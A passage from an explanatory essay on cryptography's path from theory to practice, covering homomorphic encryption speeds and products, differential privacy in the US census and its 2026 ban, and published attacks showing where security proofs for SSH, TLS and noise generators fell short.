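| Gentry and Halevi, 2010 | One processor | 1 bit | 30 seconds to 30 minutes |
| Ducas and Micciancio, 2014 | Personal computer | 1 bit | 0.5 seconds |
| SHIP, 2025, as reported by Köstler and Guimarães | 32 processor cores | 4,096 numbers | 0.215 seconds |
| Köstler and Guimarães, 2026 | 32 processor threads | 1 number | 0.0046 seconds |
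| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, 2026 | One graphics card | 16,384 numbers | 0.0048 seconds |

The last row works out to about 0.3 microseconds per number, but the numbers are accurate to only about seven bits, and the server can do just one multiplication before the next refresh. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues cite a slower refresh that may be more useful. It takes 14.5 milliseconds on a single data-center chip but keeps about 20 bits of accuracy and allows 18 multiplications in a row.

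### How much slower than ordinary computing?

That table compares the times of different encrypted calculations. Figures for overhead, which compare encrypted computing with unprotected computing, are harder to find. Some of the clearest are in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026). HEIR is Google's software for converting ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data.

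| Program | Encrypted | Plain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud detector | 2 seconds, one processor thread | 0.5 milliseconds, processor | 4,000 |
| Recommender model | 5 minutes, one processor thread | 10 milliseconds, processor | 30,000 |
| The same recommender | 0.5 seconds, graphics chip | 10 milliseconds, processor | 50 |

The fraud detector is a small neural network that needs no bootstrapping, and its time excludes key setup and network transfer. The recommender's ratio of 50 understates the slowdown, because only the encrypted version ran on a graphics chip. The first two ratios agree with an IEEE Spectrum report, quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*, that computing on encrypted data is thousands or even tens of thousands of times slower on current hardware.

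Dedicated chips should help. In February 2026, Intel demonstrated one called Heracles, which it had worked on with Microsoft under a program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to Tom's Hardware, Heracles performs the basic operations of homomorphic encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor. Both machines were doing encrypted work, so this doesn't mean that encrypted computing is now about as fast as plain computing. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept and notes that there are few encrypted workloads for it to speed up. Other designs are projected to perform bootstrapping in about a millisecond, but Agulló-Domingo and colleagues point out that those times come from simulations and that nobody sells the chips.

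### What people use it for

Most homomorphic encryption in consumer products is used only for lookups. In 2021 Microsoft's Edge browser began using it to check saved passwords against a list of leaked ones without revealing the saved passwords to Microsoft. In 2024 Apple added encrypted lookups to the iPhone to identify unknown callers and recognize landmarks in photos.

The whole-number scheme shows why lookups take little computation. Suppose a server holds the bits 1, 0, 1 and a phone needs to fetch the third. The phone sends encryptions of 0, 0 and 1, with noise 4, 2 and 5. The server adds the first and third encryptions, because those are the positions where its database holds a 1. The total noise is 9, which is odd, so the phone decrypts the result as 1. To fetch the second bit, the phone would send encryptions of 0, 1 and 0, with noise 4, 7 and 2. The server would again add the first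 and third, and the total noise would be 6, which is even and means 0. The server does the same thing both times and can't tell which bit the phone is fetching. Because the server only has to add, the noise stays low and the server never needs to bootstrap.

Even so, the server has to go through the whole database, because skipping a record would reveal that the phone hadn't requested it. Apple's landmark search saves work by searching only part of the database at a time. Since this could reveal something about the photo, phones also send fake queries, and a relay hides who is asking. Niobium (2026), which runs an encrypted cloud service, offers a similar search for businesses.

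The most ambitious public system so far is Bel-0, a chatbot that the Belgian company Belfort released on November 30, 2026. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, reports that it runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, on eight Nvidia B200 chips. It produces 1.7 tokens (words or word fragments) a second and must bootstrap in each of the model's 32 layers. According to Faisal (2026), in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, it is about 70 times slower than a normal chatbot. The computational overhead is even larger, because Bel-0 serves one person at a time, while an ordinary model shares its chips among many users.

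According to Belfort's *Current limitations*, all users of the public preview share one secret key, and the company has published the number that generates it, so anyone who intercepts a message can read it. Belfort tells people to use the preview only for test data. De Poorter, who runs the company, writes that only the user holds the key, but that isn't true of the preview. Testers have run the system with their own keys, but each key requires the server to store about 45 gigabytes of extra data.

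### Standards

In 2017 researchers and companies including Microsoft, IBM and Intel formed the group HomomorphicEncryption.org, which published recommended key sizes the following year. The international standards body ISO issued a standard in 2019 for older systems that allow only one kind of operation, but it was still drafting one for fully homomorphic schemes in 2025.

The lack of a standard has probably done little harm so far. Apple makes both the phone and the lookup software, so unlike the companies that built 5G, it doesn't need to agree on a format with anyone. Banks and hospitals may care more, because they often have to use approved cryptography. But for now speed is the bigger obstacle to selling to them, since corporate buyers won't accept long delays, as The Stack notes.

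### Which costs can engineers reduce?

Engineers can still make the arithmetic much faster. Moving Kun's recommender to a graphics chip made it about 600 times faster. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues made one kind of bootstrapping three to five times faster on ordinary processors just by reorganizing the calculation.

Better security analysis can also reduce the computation needed. Köstler and Guimarães found that earlier papers had underestimated the work some attacks require by a factor of at least 2²⁵, or about 33 million, and had therefore used larger settings than they needed. With more accurate estimates, a single value can be bootstrapped with polynomials of 8,192 terms instead of 32,768. But these settings leave little margin, so a better attack would require larger settings and more computation again. Homomorphic encryption also uses much larger structured blocks than ML-KEM, so improvements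 to Anthropic's quantum algorithm for lattices could threaten homomorphic encryption first.

Other overhead comes from the method itself. Encrypted data needs room for noise, which makes it bulky. A Bel-0 prompt of at most 128 tokens, or roughly 500 characters, takes up about half a megabyte once encrypted. The server also can't see the data, and *SoK* (Bian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the basic constraint on encrypted programs. An ordinary program that reaches an "if" follows one branch, but an encrypted one has to calculate both and combine the results. An ordinary search through a million sorted records takes about 20 comparisons, but an encrypted search normally has to touch all million, which is 50,000 times as many. Faster chips shorten each step but don't reduce the number of steps.

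Even this limit isn't absolute. In 2023 Wei-Kai Lin, Ethan Mook and Daniel Wichs showed that a server can prepare its database in advance so that each private lookup reads only a small part of it, though the prepared database is far too large for practical use. Nobody has proved that encrypted computing must be thousands of times slower than plain computing. Better hardware could speed up programs with few branches, such as neural networks, the most, while programs that search or branch a lot will probably stay slow for longer.

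### The milestones

| Milestone | Private lookups | General encrypted computation |
|---|---|---|
| Formal definition | 1978 for the goal, 1982 for secure encryption | Same |
| Proof of possibility | By 2009, given a hardness assumption | 2009, given a hardness assumption |
| Practical construction | 2011–2012 (leveled schemes) | 2014–2017 for small programs |
| First real system | 2021 (Microsoft Edge) | Test preview of a chatbot in 2026 (Bel-0) |
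| Standard | Recommended key sizes in 2018, ISO standard still in draft in 2025 | Same |
| Default use | 2024, for landmark search on iPhones | Not reached |

Microsoft released its password check 12 years after Gentry's proof and 43 years after Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos posed the problem. Neither that check nor Apple's lookups use bootstrapping, the part of Gentry's work that made unlimited computation possible. Seventeen years after his proof, general computation on encrypted data still takes too much computing power for everyday use.

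## How did differential privacy reach the US census, and why was it banned there in 2026?

Differential privacy limits what statistics about confidential data reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise to the statistics. Encryption can't provide this protection for published statistics. Four computer scientists defined differential privacy in 2006, and the US Census Bureau used it for the tables from the 2020 census. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned this kind of noise from the bureau's new statistics.

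### How statistics reveal individuals

A few harmless-looking averages can reveal the age of everyone in a small group. Suppose two women and a man live on a block, and an agency publishes their median age (30), their mean age (44) and the mean age of the women (54). The three ages add up to 132 and the women's ages add up to 108, so the man is 24. The median age of 30 must therefore belong to one of the women, which makes the other 78.

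In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in a database's answers don't stop an attacker from reconstructing most of its contents. They considered a database with one secret bit per person and an attacker who asks how many 1s there are in various random groups of people. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, the attacker can recover almost the whole database.

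Suppose a database covers 10,000 people and every published answer is within 10 of the truth. If a guess at the database is wrong for a quarter of the people, its count for a random group will typically be about 25 or more away from the true count. A guess that fits the published answer can be at most 20 away, so each question has roughly a 40 percent chance or better of ruling this guess out. After 20,000 questions, almost certainly no guess this bad survives, even though there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible databases. Dinur and Nissim also showed that a computer can find a surviving guess efficiently.

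This result sets a limit, as Shannon's did for noisy channels. No agency can accurately answer an unlimited number of questions about its records and still keep them secret, whatever protection it uses.

### The 2006 definition

Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith compared what happens with and without one person's data. A method M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

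P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S].

When ε is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely whether or not any given person took part.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes, using differential privacy with ε = 0.5. One person can change the count by at most 1, so the clinic adds a random number from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/0.5 = 2. Its density at x is ¼ × e^(−|x|/2), and the noise is between −6 and 6 about 95 percent of the time.

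If the true count is 100 with Alice and 99 without her, the clinic might publish 103 in either case. With Alice the noise would have to be 3, which has density 0.056. Without her it would have to be 4, which has density 0.034. The first density is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the second, and no other output gives a bigger ratio. An observer who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Alice has diabetes can be at most 62 percent sure after seeing the published count.

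That limit holds even if the observer knows everything about the other patients and has unlimited computing power, so unlike most of cryptography, it doesn't rely on the assumption that some problem is hard to compute. It covers only what Alice's own record adds. If the clinic's statistics show that most smokers get lung disease, people may conclude that Alice, who smokes, probably will too, but they could have concluded this without her data.

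Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. Ten counts with ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 5, which allows the odds to change by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the clinic published the same count 1,000 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the results and recover the exact number. A publisher therefore has to fix a total privacy budget and divide it among everything it releases. Later theorems gave better bounds, which grow roughly with the square root of the number of releases but have a tiny probability of being exceeded.

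### Commuters, browsers and phones

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy very early. In 2008 it used a variant for OnTheMap, a website that shows where people live and work. The bureau protected workers' home locations by publishing artificial records generated from a noisy model of the real ones, with an ε of 8.6.

Google began using differential privacy in its Chrome browser in 2014, with a system called RAPPOR. Each browser adds noise to its answers before sending them, so Google never receives the true ones. The basic idea comes from a 1965 survey method. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes 75 percent of the time, and anyone else says yes 25 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε,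 the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 1.1. If 40 percent of people say yes, the true share is about 30 percent, because 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4.

This protects people from the company itself, but it needs far more noise. With 10,000 people, the estimated count is typically off by about 90. An organization that held the true answers could publish the count with an error of about one for the same ε.

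Apple followed in 2016, with a system for learning which emoji and new words people type. It didn't publish its parameters at first. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues examined the Mac software and found an ε of 1 or 2 for each item sent, but as much as 16 a day in total, with the privacy budget renewed daily. Apple disputed the total, saying that it doesn't link a user's reports to each other. Apple's claim may be true, but the purpose of adding noise on the device is to protect users without requiring them to trust the company.

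### The 2020 census

Federal law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which randomly exchanges details between records (Desfontaines, *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*). In 2010 the bureau still published the exact number of people it had counted in each block.

The bureau then attacked its own 2010 tables. From about 6 billion published numbers, its researchers reconstructed a record for each of the country's 309 million residents. About 46 percent of these matched a confidential record exactly on block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, and 71 percent matched when allowing ages to differ by a year. The researchers linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases and correctly identified 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population.

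Two demographers at the University of Minnesota, Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, objected that the experiment had no control group. In a block with many residents, a made-up person of a random age and sex will often match somebody. They simulated this and found that chance could account for most of the bureau's matches.

That was a serious flaw in the headline figures. In 2023 the bureau's researchers published stronger evidence. They reported that an attacker could use published data alone to verify that the reconstruction was perfect in 70 percent of blocks, which contained 97 million people. For 3.4 million people in those blocks who differed from most of their neighbors, the researchers inferred race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy. Guessing the most common answer fails for these people, so chance is a poor explanation. The law protects answers about race and ethnicity too,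 though one can question how much harm it does to learn a stranger's.

Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, writes that the bureau chose differential privacy because it preserved more useful data than the other methods that stopped the attack. But the results were less accurate than in 2010, and users could now see how large the errors were.

Errors mattered most in small places. An error of 5 people hardly matters in a city, but it is a tenth of a village of 50. Some errors arose because the noise made some counts negative, and the software had to replace them. If a true count is zero, the noise has scale 2, and every negative result becomes zero, the average published count is 1. A thousand empty categories would then gain about 1,000 people, and larger categories would have to lose them because the state's total is fixed. The early test data had this problem, and the bureau reduced it by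 settling the larger totals first.

The bureau also increased the privacy budget, ε. For the tables about people, ε rose from 4 in the 2019 test data to 10.3 by April 2021 and to a final 17.14 that June. Another 2.47 for housing brought the total for the redistricting tables to 19.61, and later tables from the same census used more.

Alabama sued in March 2021 to stop the new method. The state eventually dropped the case, and mapmakers across the country drew voting districts with the noisy data (NPR report in Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). The bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine seats in Congress. A second suit, in Florida, challenged the method in 2025. A court dismissed it on February 3, 2026, because the plaintiffs had waited too long (Loyola Law School, 2026).

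### What do the deployed values promise?

| System | ε | Largest change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic example | 0.5 | 1.65 times |
| OnTheMap, 2008 | 8.6 | About 5,400 times |
| Apple's Mac software, 2016 | Up to 16 a day | About 9 million times a day |
| Census redistricting tables, 2021 | 19.61 | About 330 million times |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | 2 | 7.4 times |

The total ε for the census guarantees almost no privacy in the worst case. An observer who gave a fact about someone a one-in-a-million chance could, in principle, become more than 99 percent sure of it. That worst case assumes an attacker who combines all the tables and already knows about everyone else. The bureau gave only about 4 percent of its privacy-loss budget for population data to the tables for individual blocks. If someone already knows a person's neighborhood and wants to find out which block she lives on, the relevant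 ε is about 3, so the published data can raise the odds of any particular block by a factor of at most about 20. Beyond that, the case for the 2020 method rests on experiments in which reconstruction attacks did badly. Faults in the software that generates the noise can weaken the guarantee further.

VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has a much smaller ε. Google researchers worked out how to train neural networks with differential privacy in 2016. Training adjusts a model after each batch of examples, and their method limits how much any one example can contribute to the adjustment, then adds noise to the total. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each passage of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many passages gets less protection. The model performs about as well as models trained without differential privacy five years earlier.

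In March 2025 NIST published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. They explain how to check what a product protects, but they don't set a maximum ε. NIST belongs to the Department of Commerce, which banned the noise from its other agencies' statistics 15 months later.

### The order of June 4, 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans "noise infusion", defined as adding random values to entries in a dataset, from any statistical product. The order applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or grouping ages into ranges. They may use suppression, or withholding numbers, only as a last resort. The order took effect immediately and without public comment,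 according to Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026).

The bureau can't simply go back to the methods of 2010 either, because its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. Bureau officials told a statistics conference in August that the last redistricting file without noise came from the 1980 census (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, 2026). That file had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures only for some areas.

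The order says the department's main goal is accurate and objective information, but North Carolina's state budget office points out that the order gives no reason for the change (North Carolina OSBM, 2026). A department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but did not respond to a request for examples. At the conference, officials said that noise is difficult to explain to users and described the balance between detail, accuracy and confidentiality as a policy choice.

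This argument has some merit, because a reader who sees the range 20–29 knows that the exact count is missing, whereas a 23 with noise added looks exact. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters consider the older methods more transparent. According to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), an official also told the conference that small groups have historically suffered most from privacy protection.

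Most published reaction from researchers and data users has been hostile. In *An American privacy emergency*, a post that many other researchers signed, Dwork (2026) writes that the order takes the agencies back to techniques from the early 1970s, and predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The Population Association of America and other data organizations make the same prediction in their joint *Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) says that even critics of the 2020 method are worried, and that rounding is often less accurate than modern methods.

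The clinic example shows why coarsening is weaker than Laplace noise, which never lets anyone be certain whether Alice has diabetes. Suppose 105 patients have diabetes, including Alice, and the clinic rounds to the nearest ten and publishes 110. Someone who knows about the other 104 can be certain that Alice has diabetes too, because the clinic would have published 100 if she didn't.

Rounding can also be inaccurate. If 100 blocks have 4 residents each, rounding every block to the nearest ten gives a total of zero. With Laplace noise of scale 2, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically within about 30 of the correct 400. Accurate totals matter for redistricting because mapmakers build districts out of blocks. Officials said that random rounding is still allowed, and it would fix this problem by turning each 4 into 10 with a probability of 40 percent and into 0 otherwise. But the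 published numbers would then depend on chance again, and it is hard to see why the public would trust them more than numbers with noise.

Critics also suspect a political motive behind the order, which bureau officials deny. Jarosz and colleagues say leaked plans for the 2030 census use the order to justify dropping questions about race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. The administration has since proposed removing those questions, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*. This doesn't prove a political motive, but the department has published little evidence for the order's stated purpose.

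### Delayed data and what happens next

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey, which provides yearly figures on subjects such as income, housing and language. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) left the release date for the 2025 figures open while it looked for methods that complied with the order. A month later The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, urged the Secretary of Commerce to resolve the problem.

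The Census Bureau released its *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) on October 29, about seven weeks later in the year than the previous estimates, which came out on September 11 according to its *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025). The 1-year estimates were also the easier case, since their main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people.

The survey's five-year figures go down to neighborhoods called block groups. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the next set in January 2027. Four of the five years of data in that set will have the old protection, and the first set entirely without noise will be for 2029. The Association of Public Data Users expects rural areas to lose the most. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people, and the bureau may struggle to publish even county figures for them.

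As of early December 2026, the order is still in force. It doesn't affect data the bureau has already published, including the 2020 census tables. The program behind OnTheMap can keep some of its noise for now, because agreements with 12 states require it. The bureau plans to publish test data for the 2030 census in mid-2027. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that most mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable.

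A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* (2026) says the Congress that takes office in January could also oppose the changes. But bureau staff had planned the 2030 census around adding noise, and they now have to spend the years until then on something else.

### Why one order was enough

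Nobody has found a mistake in the theorems behind differential privacy. The Census Bureau had to stop using it because the department above it objected to adding noise to the statistics. Adoption was quick because only one agency had to make the change, but this also meant that a single order could end it. Encryption on the web would be harder to remove because browser makers, website owners and certificate authorities in many countries all depend on it.

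Differential privacy was also politically vulnerable because the people it protects don't notice when it works, while planners and demographers saw the errors in tables they used every day.

| Milestone | Differential privacy |
|---|---|
| Formal definition | 2006 |
| Proof of possibility | 2006 |
| Practical construction | 2006 for counts, 2016 for training neural networks |
| First real system | 2008 (OnTheMap) |
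| Standard | No technical standard, NIST guidelines for evaluation in 2025 |
| Default use | 2021 for US census tables, banned in new products since June 2026 |

Differential privacy was first used in a real system two years after it was defined and in census tables 15 years after. The ban followed less than five years after the tables.

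## How much of the theorem survives in the deployed system?

A security proof can be correct and still guarantee little about the product built on it. Attackers may be able to do something the proof didn't account for, or the software may leak information that the mathematical design would protect. The proven level of security may also be too weak at the key sizes people use, or the proof may assume a kind of arithmetic that computers don't perform. As a result, people have sometimes relied on a system for years before its guarantee was true.

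### The attacker in the SSH proof

SSH sends its traffic in packets, each with an authentication code that lets the receiver detect tampering. In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2002), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre showed that SSH's encryption fell short of strict definitions of security. They proposed small changes and proved the changed versions secure. One of the changes, counter mode, became an official option in the IETF's *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006), which cites the proof.

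*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) presented an attack that the proof did not cover. It exploits the packet's length, which SSH encrypts in the first four bytes. The server has to decrypt the length to find where the packet ends before it can check the authentication code.

1. The attacker copies an encrypted block that she wants to read and sends it to the server as the start of a new packet.
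2. The server decrypts the block and treats the first 32 bits as a length.
3. The attacker sends random data, a little at a time, until the server reports a bad authentication code. The amount of data she has sent tells her the 32-bit number.
4. From that number she calculates the first 32 bits of the secret text.

The last step is easy in CBC mode, which most SSH connections used at the time. To decrypt a block, the server runs the cipher backwards and adds the previous encrypted block, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the numbers are four bits long and the server waits for 0101. If the encrypted block before the injected one was 1100, the cipher's output was 0101 + 1100 = 1001. If the previous encrypted block in the original message was 0011, the secret text was 1001 + 0011 = 1010.

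OpenSSH, the most popular version of the software, closed the connection if the length looked implausible. That cut the attacker's chance of learning 32 bits to about 1 in 262,144, and each attempt used up a connection, so the danger was small unless some program kept reconnecting and sending the same password. But one of the four proven variants would have been easier to attack. If OpenSSH had adopted it in the obvious way, an attacker could have recovered 32 bits of a repeated secret within 16,400 connections.

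The 2002 proof was mathematically correct, but in its model packets arrived whole and had no length field, so an attacker could not send a packet in pieces and watch how the receiver reacted.

The repair was quick because counter mode resisted the attack and was already a standard. OpenSSH soon made it the preferred choice, before anyone had proved that it resisted this kind of attack. *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption* (Paterson and Watson, 2010) later proved counter mode secure in a model where data can arrive in pieces.

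Many servers never switched. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues) reported an internet scan from late 2015 that found 130,980 OpenSSH servers probably still open to the 2009 attack. The paper also proved three newer modes secure, but *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) pointed out that two of those proofs wrongly assume both sides start counting messages from zero when encryption begins. SSH starts counting earlier, during the unencrypted opening of the connection. An attacker can insert a harmless message there, which puts the receiver's count one ahead, and later delete the first encrypted message. The counts then match again, so neither side notices the loss. About 72 percent of SSH servers supported a vulnerable mode.

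*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) has since provided the first formal model that covers this attack. Of the eight modes it examines, only AES-GCM is secure against all three kinds of attacker in the model. Counter mode in its original form is secure against an attacker who sees only encrypted packets, but not against one who also knows their contents.

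Sometimes the proof describes a slightly different protocol from the deployed one. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they send each other points on an elliptic curve and display a six-digit number for the owner to compare. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, explain that a 2009 proof assumed this number depended on both coordinates of each point, while real devices used only one. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann replaced the other coordinate with zero as the points passed between the devices. A quarter of the time, both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

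### Leaks in the software

Most proofs about encryption assume that an attacker sees only the messages a computer sends. In 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can also learn from how long the computer takes to calculate them. The private exponent 27 from the earlier RSA example is 11011 in binary. To decrypt a message with it, a computer squares a number at each digit and does an extra multiplication wherever the digit is 1. Some multiplications take slightly longer than others, depending on the message. The attacker times many decryptions and guesses the digits one by one. If a digit is 1, the messages that should cause a slow multiplication at that step will take longer on average. The usual defense is to multiply each message by a random number before decrypting it, so that the attacker can't predict which steps will be slow.

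Two years later, Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs attacked the random padding that early web encryption put around RSA messages. Correctly padded messages lie within a narrow range of numbers, and many servers sent a distinctive error when a decrypted number fell outside it. Anyone can multiply an RSA message while it is encrypted, so an attacker could send altered versions of a recorded message and see which ones the server accepted.

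Suppose n = 55 and the server accepts only the numbers 10 to 14. The attacker multiplies the hidden message by 5:

| Possible message | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of 5 × message | 50 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If the server accepts the result, the message must be 13. At realistic sizes, each accepted number narrows the range a little, and Bleichenbacher needed about a million attempts.

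This padding had no security proof, but in 2001 James Manger found a similar attack on a padding method that did. His attack used error messages, or the time a server took to reject a message. Koblitz and Menezes describe a longer series of proofs and attacks in TLS. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption with authentication codes was secure, and assured users that current implementations were safe. But the proof omitted the padding, and an attack published in 2003 exploited padding errors. The designers changed the protocol, and a 2011 proof showed that the new version was secure if the receiver never revealed why it rejected a message. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson used a small remaining difference in timing to work out why messages were rejected.

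Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, was caused by a missing length check in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers used for TLS, and not by a flaw in the cryptography. OpenSSL let one side of a connection send a short message and ask for it back to check that the connection was alive. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check it. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private key. The theorems about RSA remained true, but they don't protect a server whose private key an attacker can read.

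### Proofs that lose too much

When a security proof turns an attack into a solution to a hard problem, the solution usually succeeds less often than the attack. Suppose a billion people, about 2³⁰, use a scheme, and an attacker wins by breaking any one of their keys. A simple proof embeds the hard problem in one person's key, so it solves the problem only if the attacker breaks that key. This happens about once in 2³⁰ attempts.

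If the hard problem takes 2¹¹² operations, roughly the usual estimate for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁸² operations. A machine that does a billion billion operations a second would need about 165 million years for 2¹¹² operations, but only 56 days for 2⁸².

The loss may be a weakness in the proof, which a better proof would remove. It can also be a real reduction in security. Koblitz and Menezes cite an attack on message authentication codes that, when there are n users, is n times faster than the best general attack on a single user.

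Koblitz and Menezes's most extreme example is a random-number generator that repeatedly squares a number, keeps the remainder on division by n, and outputs a few of its bits each time. A theorem says that the number of bits it can safely output grows like log log n. Some people took this to mean 9 bits per step for a 768-bit n, since log₂ 768 is about 9.6. When Koblitz and Menezes put actual values into one of the detailed proofs, it guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time was below a large negative number, so at that size the theorem rules out no attackers.

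Koblitz, who co-invented elliptic-curve cryptography, and Menezes had been making such criticisms since 2004. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to misleading papers. They prefer to call a security proof an "argument", because outsiders take "proof" to mean certainty. Oded Goldreich, one of the cryptographers behind the three-color proof, replied that it felt ridiculous to have to answer such a claim and accused them of misunderstanding the field. Jonathan Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject proofs in cryptography for falling short of pure mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes now quote that remark with approval and accept that proofs make designers more precise and rule out whole classes of attack.

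A narrower dispute concerned HMAC, a widely used authentication code. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a proof about a close relative of HMAC and concluded that it was secure for up to about 2⁶⁰ queries with a common hash function. Koblitz and Menezes objected that the proof relied on a pair of messages that must exist but nobody knows how to find. If attacks on the hash function can also use information of this kind, they become stronger, and the guarantee falls to at most 2³⁰ queries.

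Bellare replied that such proofs had always worked this way and that he had expected readers to know this. Many theorists consider these results stronger because they cover attackers who are given information that is impossible to find. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the assumption becomes stronger too, and that nobody can test it. They are right about what the theorem guarantees. But nobody has broken HMAC in this way, so the smaller number probably reflects the limits of the proof more than the security of HMAC.

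### Noise with gaps in it

The proof behind the clinic's Laplace noise assumes that the noise can take any value. Suppose it were always an even number. If the clinic published 103, the true count could be 99 but not 100, which would reveal that Alice was not among the diabetics, however large the noise was.

*On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) identified a subtler version of this flaw in ordinary software. Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, with about 16 significant digits. The standard way to generate Laplace noise is to take the logarithm of a random fraction and multiply it by the scale. Because of rounding, some results never occur. A true count of 99 rules out different results than a true count of 100, so the last few digits of a published number can show that one of the two is impossible.

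All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had this flaw. With ε at one millionth, a single answer should reveal almost nothing about which of the two databases produced it, but Mironov calculated that it would rule one of them out almost 40 percent of the time. He reconstructed a database of 18,000 records by sending fewer than 1,000 queries to PINQ, a Microsoft system, with a total ε below one millionth.

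Mironov's repair is to add the noise first and then round the result to a multiple of a power of two at least as large as the noise scale, because rounding the noise before adding it does not solve the problem. He proved that this works on real floating-point hardware, with a very slightly larger ε. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues later carried out a similar attack on Gaussian noise, including in neural networks trained with differential privacy (*Are We There Yet?*, 2021). Whole-number noise avoids the rounding problem, but they found that the time taken to generate it can reveal its size.

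### What proofs have prevented

Prevented attacks are hard to count, but TLS 1.3 can usefully be compared with SSH. In 2015 a team working on miTLS, a version of TLS with machine-checked proofs, warned that a draft no longer reset its message counters when it switched to new keys. An attacker might have been able to delete messages, much as in the later attack on SSH, though the connection would probably have failed. The designers restored the reset before release. SSH had no such reset, and its users had to install a patch in 2023.

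Even the incomplete SSH proof of 2002 was useful, because three of its four proven variants, including counter mode, resisted the 2009 attack.

Proofs now also cover some of the software. A programmer can write cryptographic code with a computer-checked proof that it calculates the right answer and never reads memory it shouldn't. The proof, or the way the code is generated, can also ensure that the order of the code's steps doesn't depend on secret data, which prevents attacks like Kocher's. Firefox began using verified elliptic-curve code from the HACL* project in 2017. In 2018, Google added code from MIT's Fiat Cryptography project to the library that Chrome and Android phones use.

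The verified code does the arithmetic and makes up only a small part of a browser. The Heartbleed bug was in the code that handles messages, which is still mostly unverified. The proofs about timing also assume that the processor takes the same time to run an instruction whatever numbers it is given, and whether this is true depends on the chip.

### When does a guarantee begin?

A deployed guarantee can fairly mean that a particular version of a system, at a stated key size, resists attackers with stated abilities as long as certain assumptions hold. Most users never see these conditions. *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters* (Judson and Feigenbaum, 2022) warns that lawyers and regulators often miss them too, even though such conditions can determine what a technology does in practice.

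The conditions also affect the dates. In each of these cases, people were using a system before anyone found a flaw that its proof did not cover:

| System | First use | Security proof | Flaw published |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.0, CBC mode | 1999 | 2001 | 2003 |
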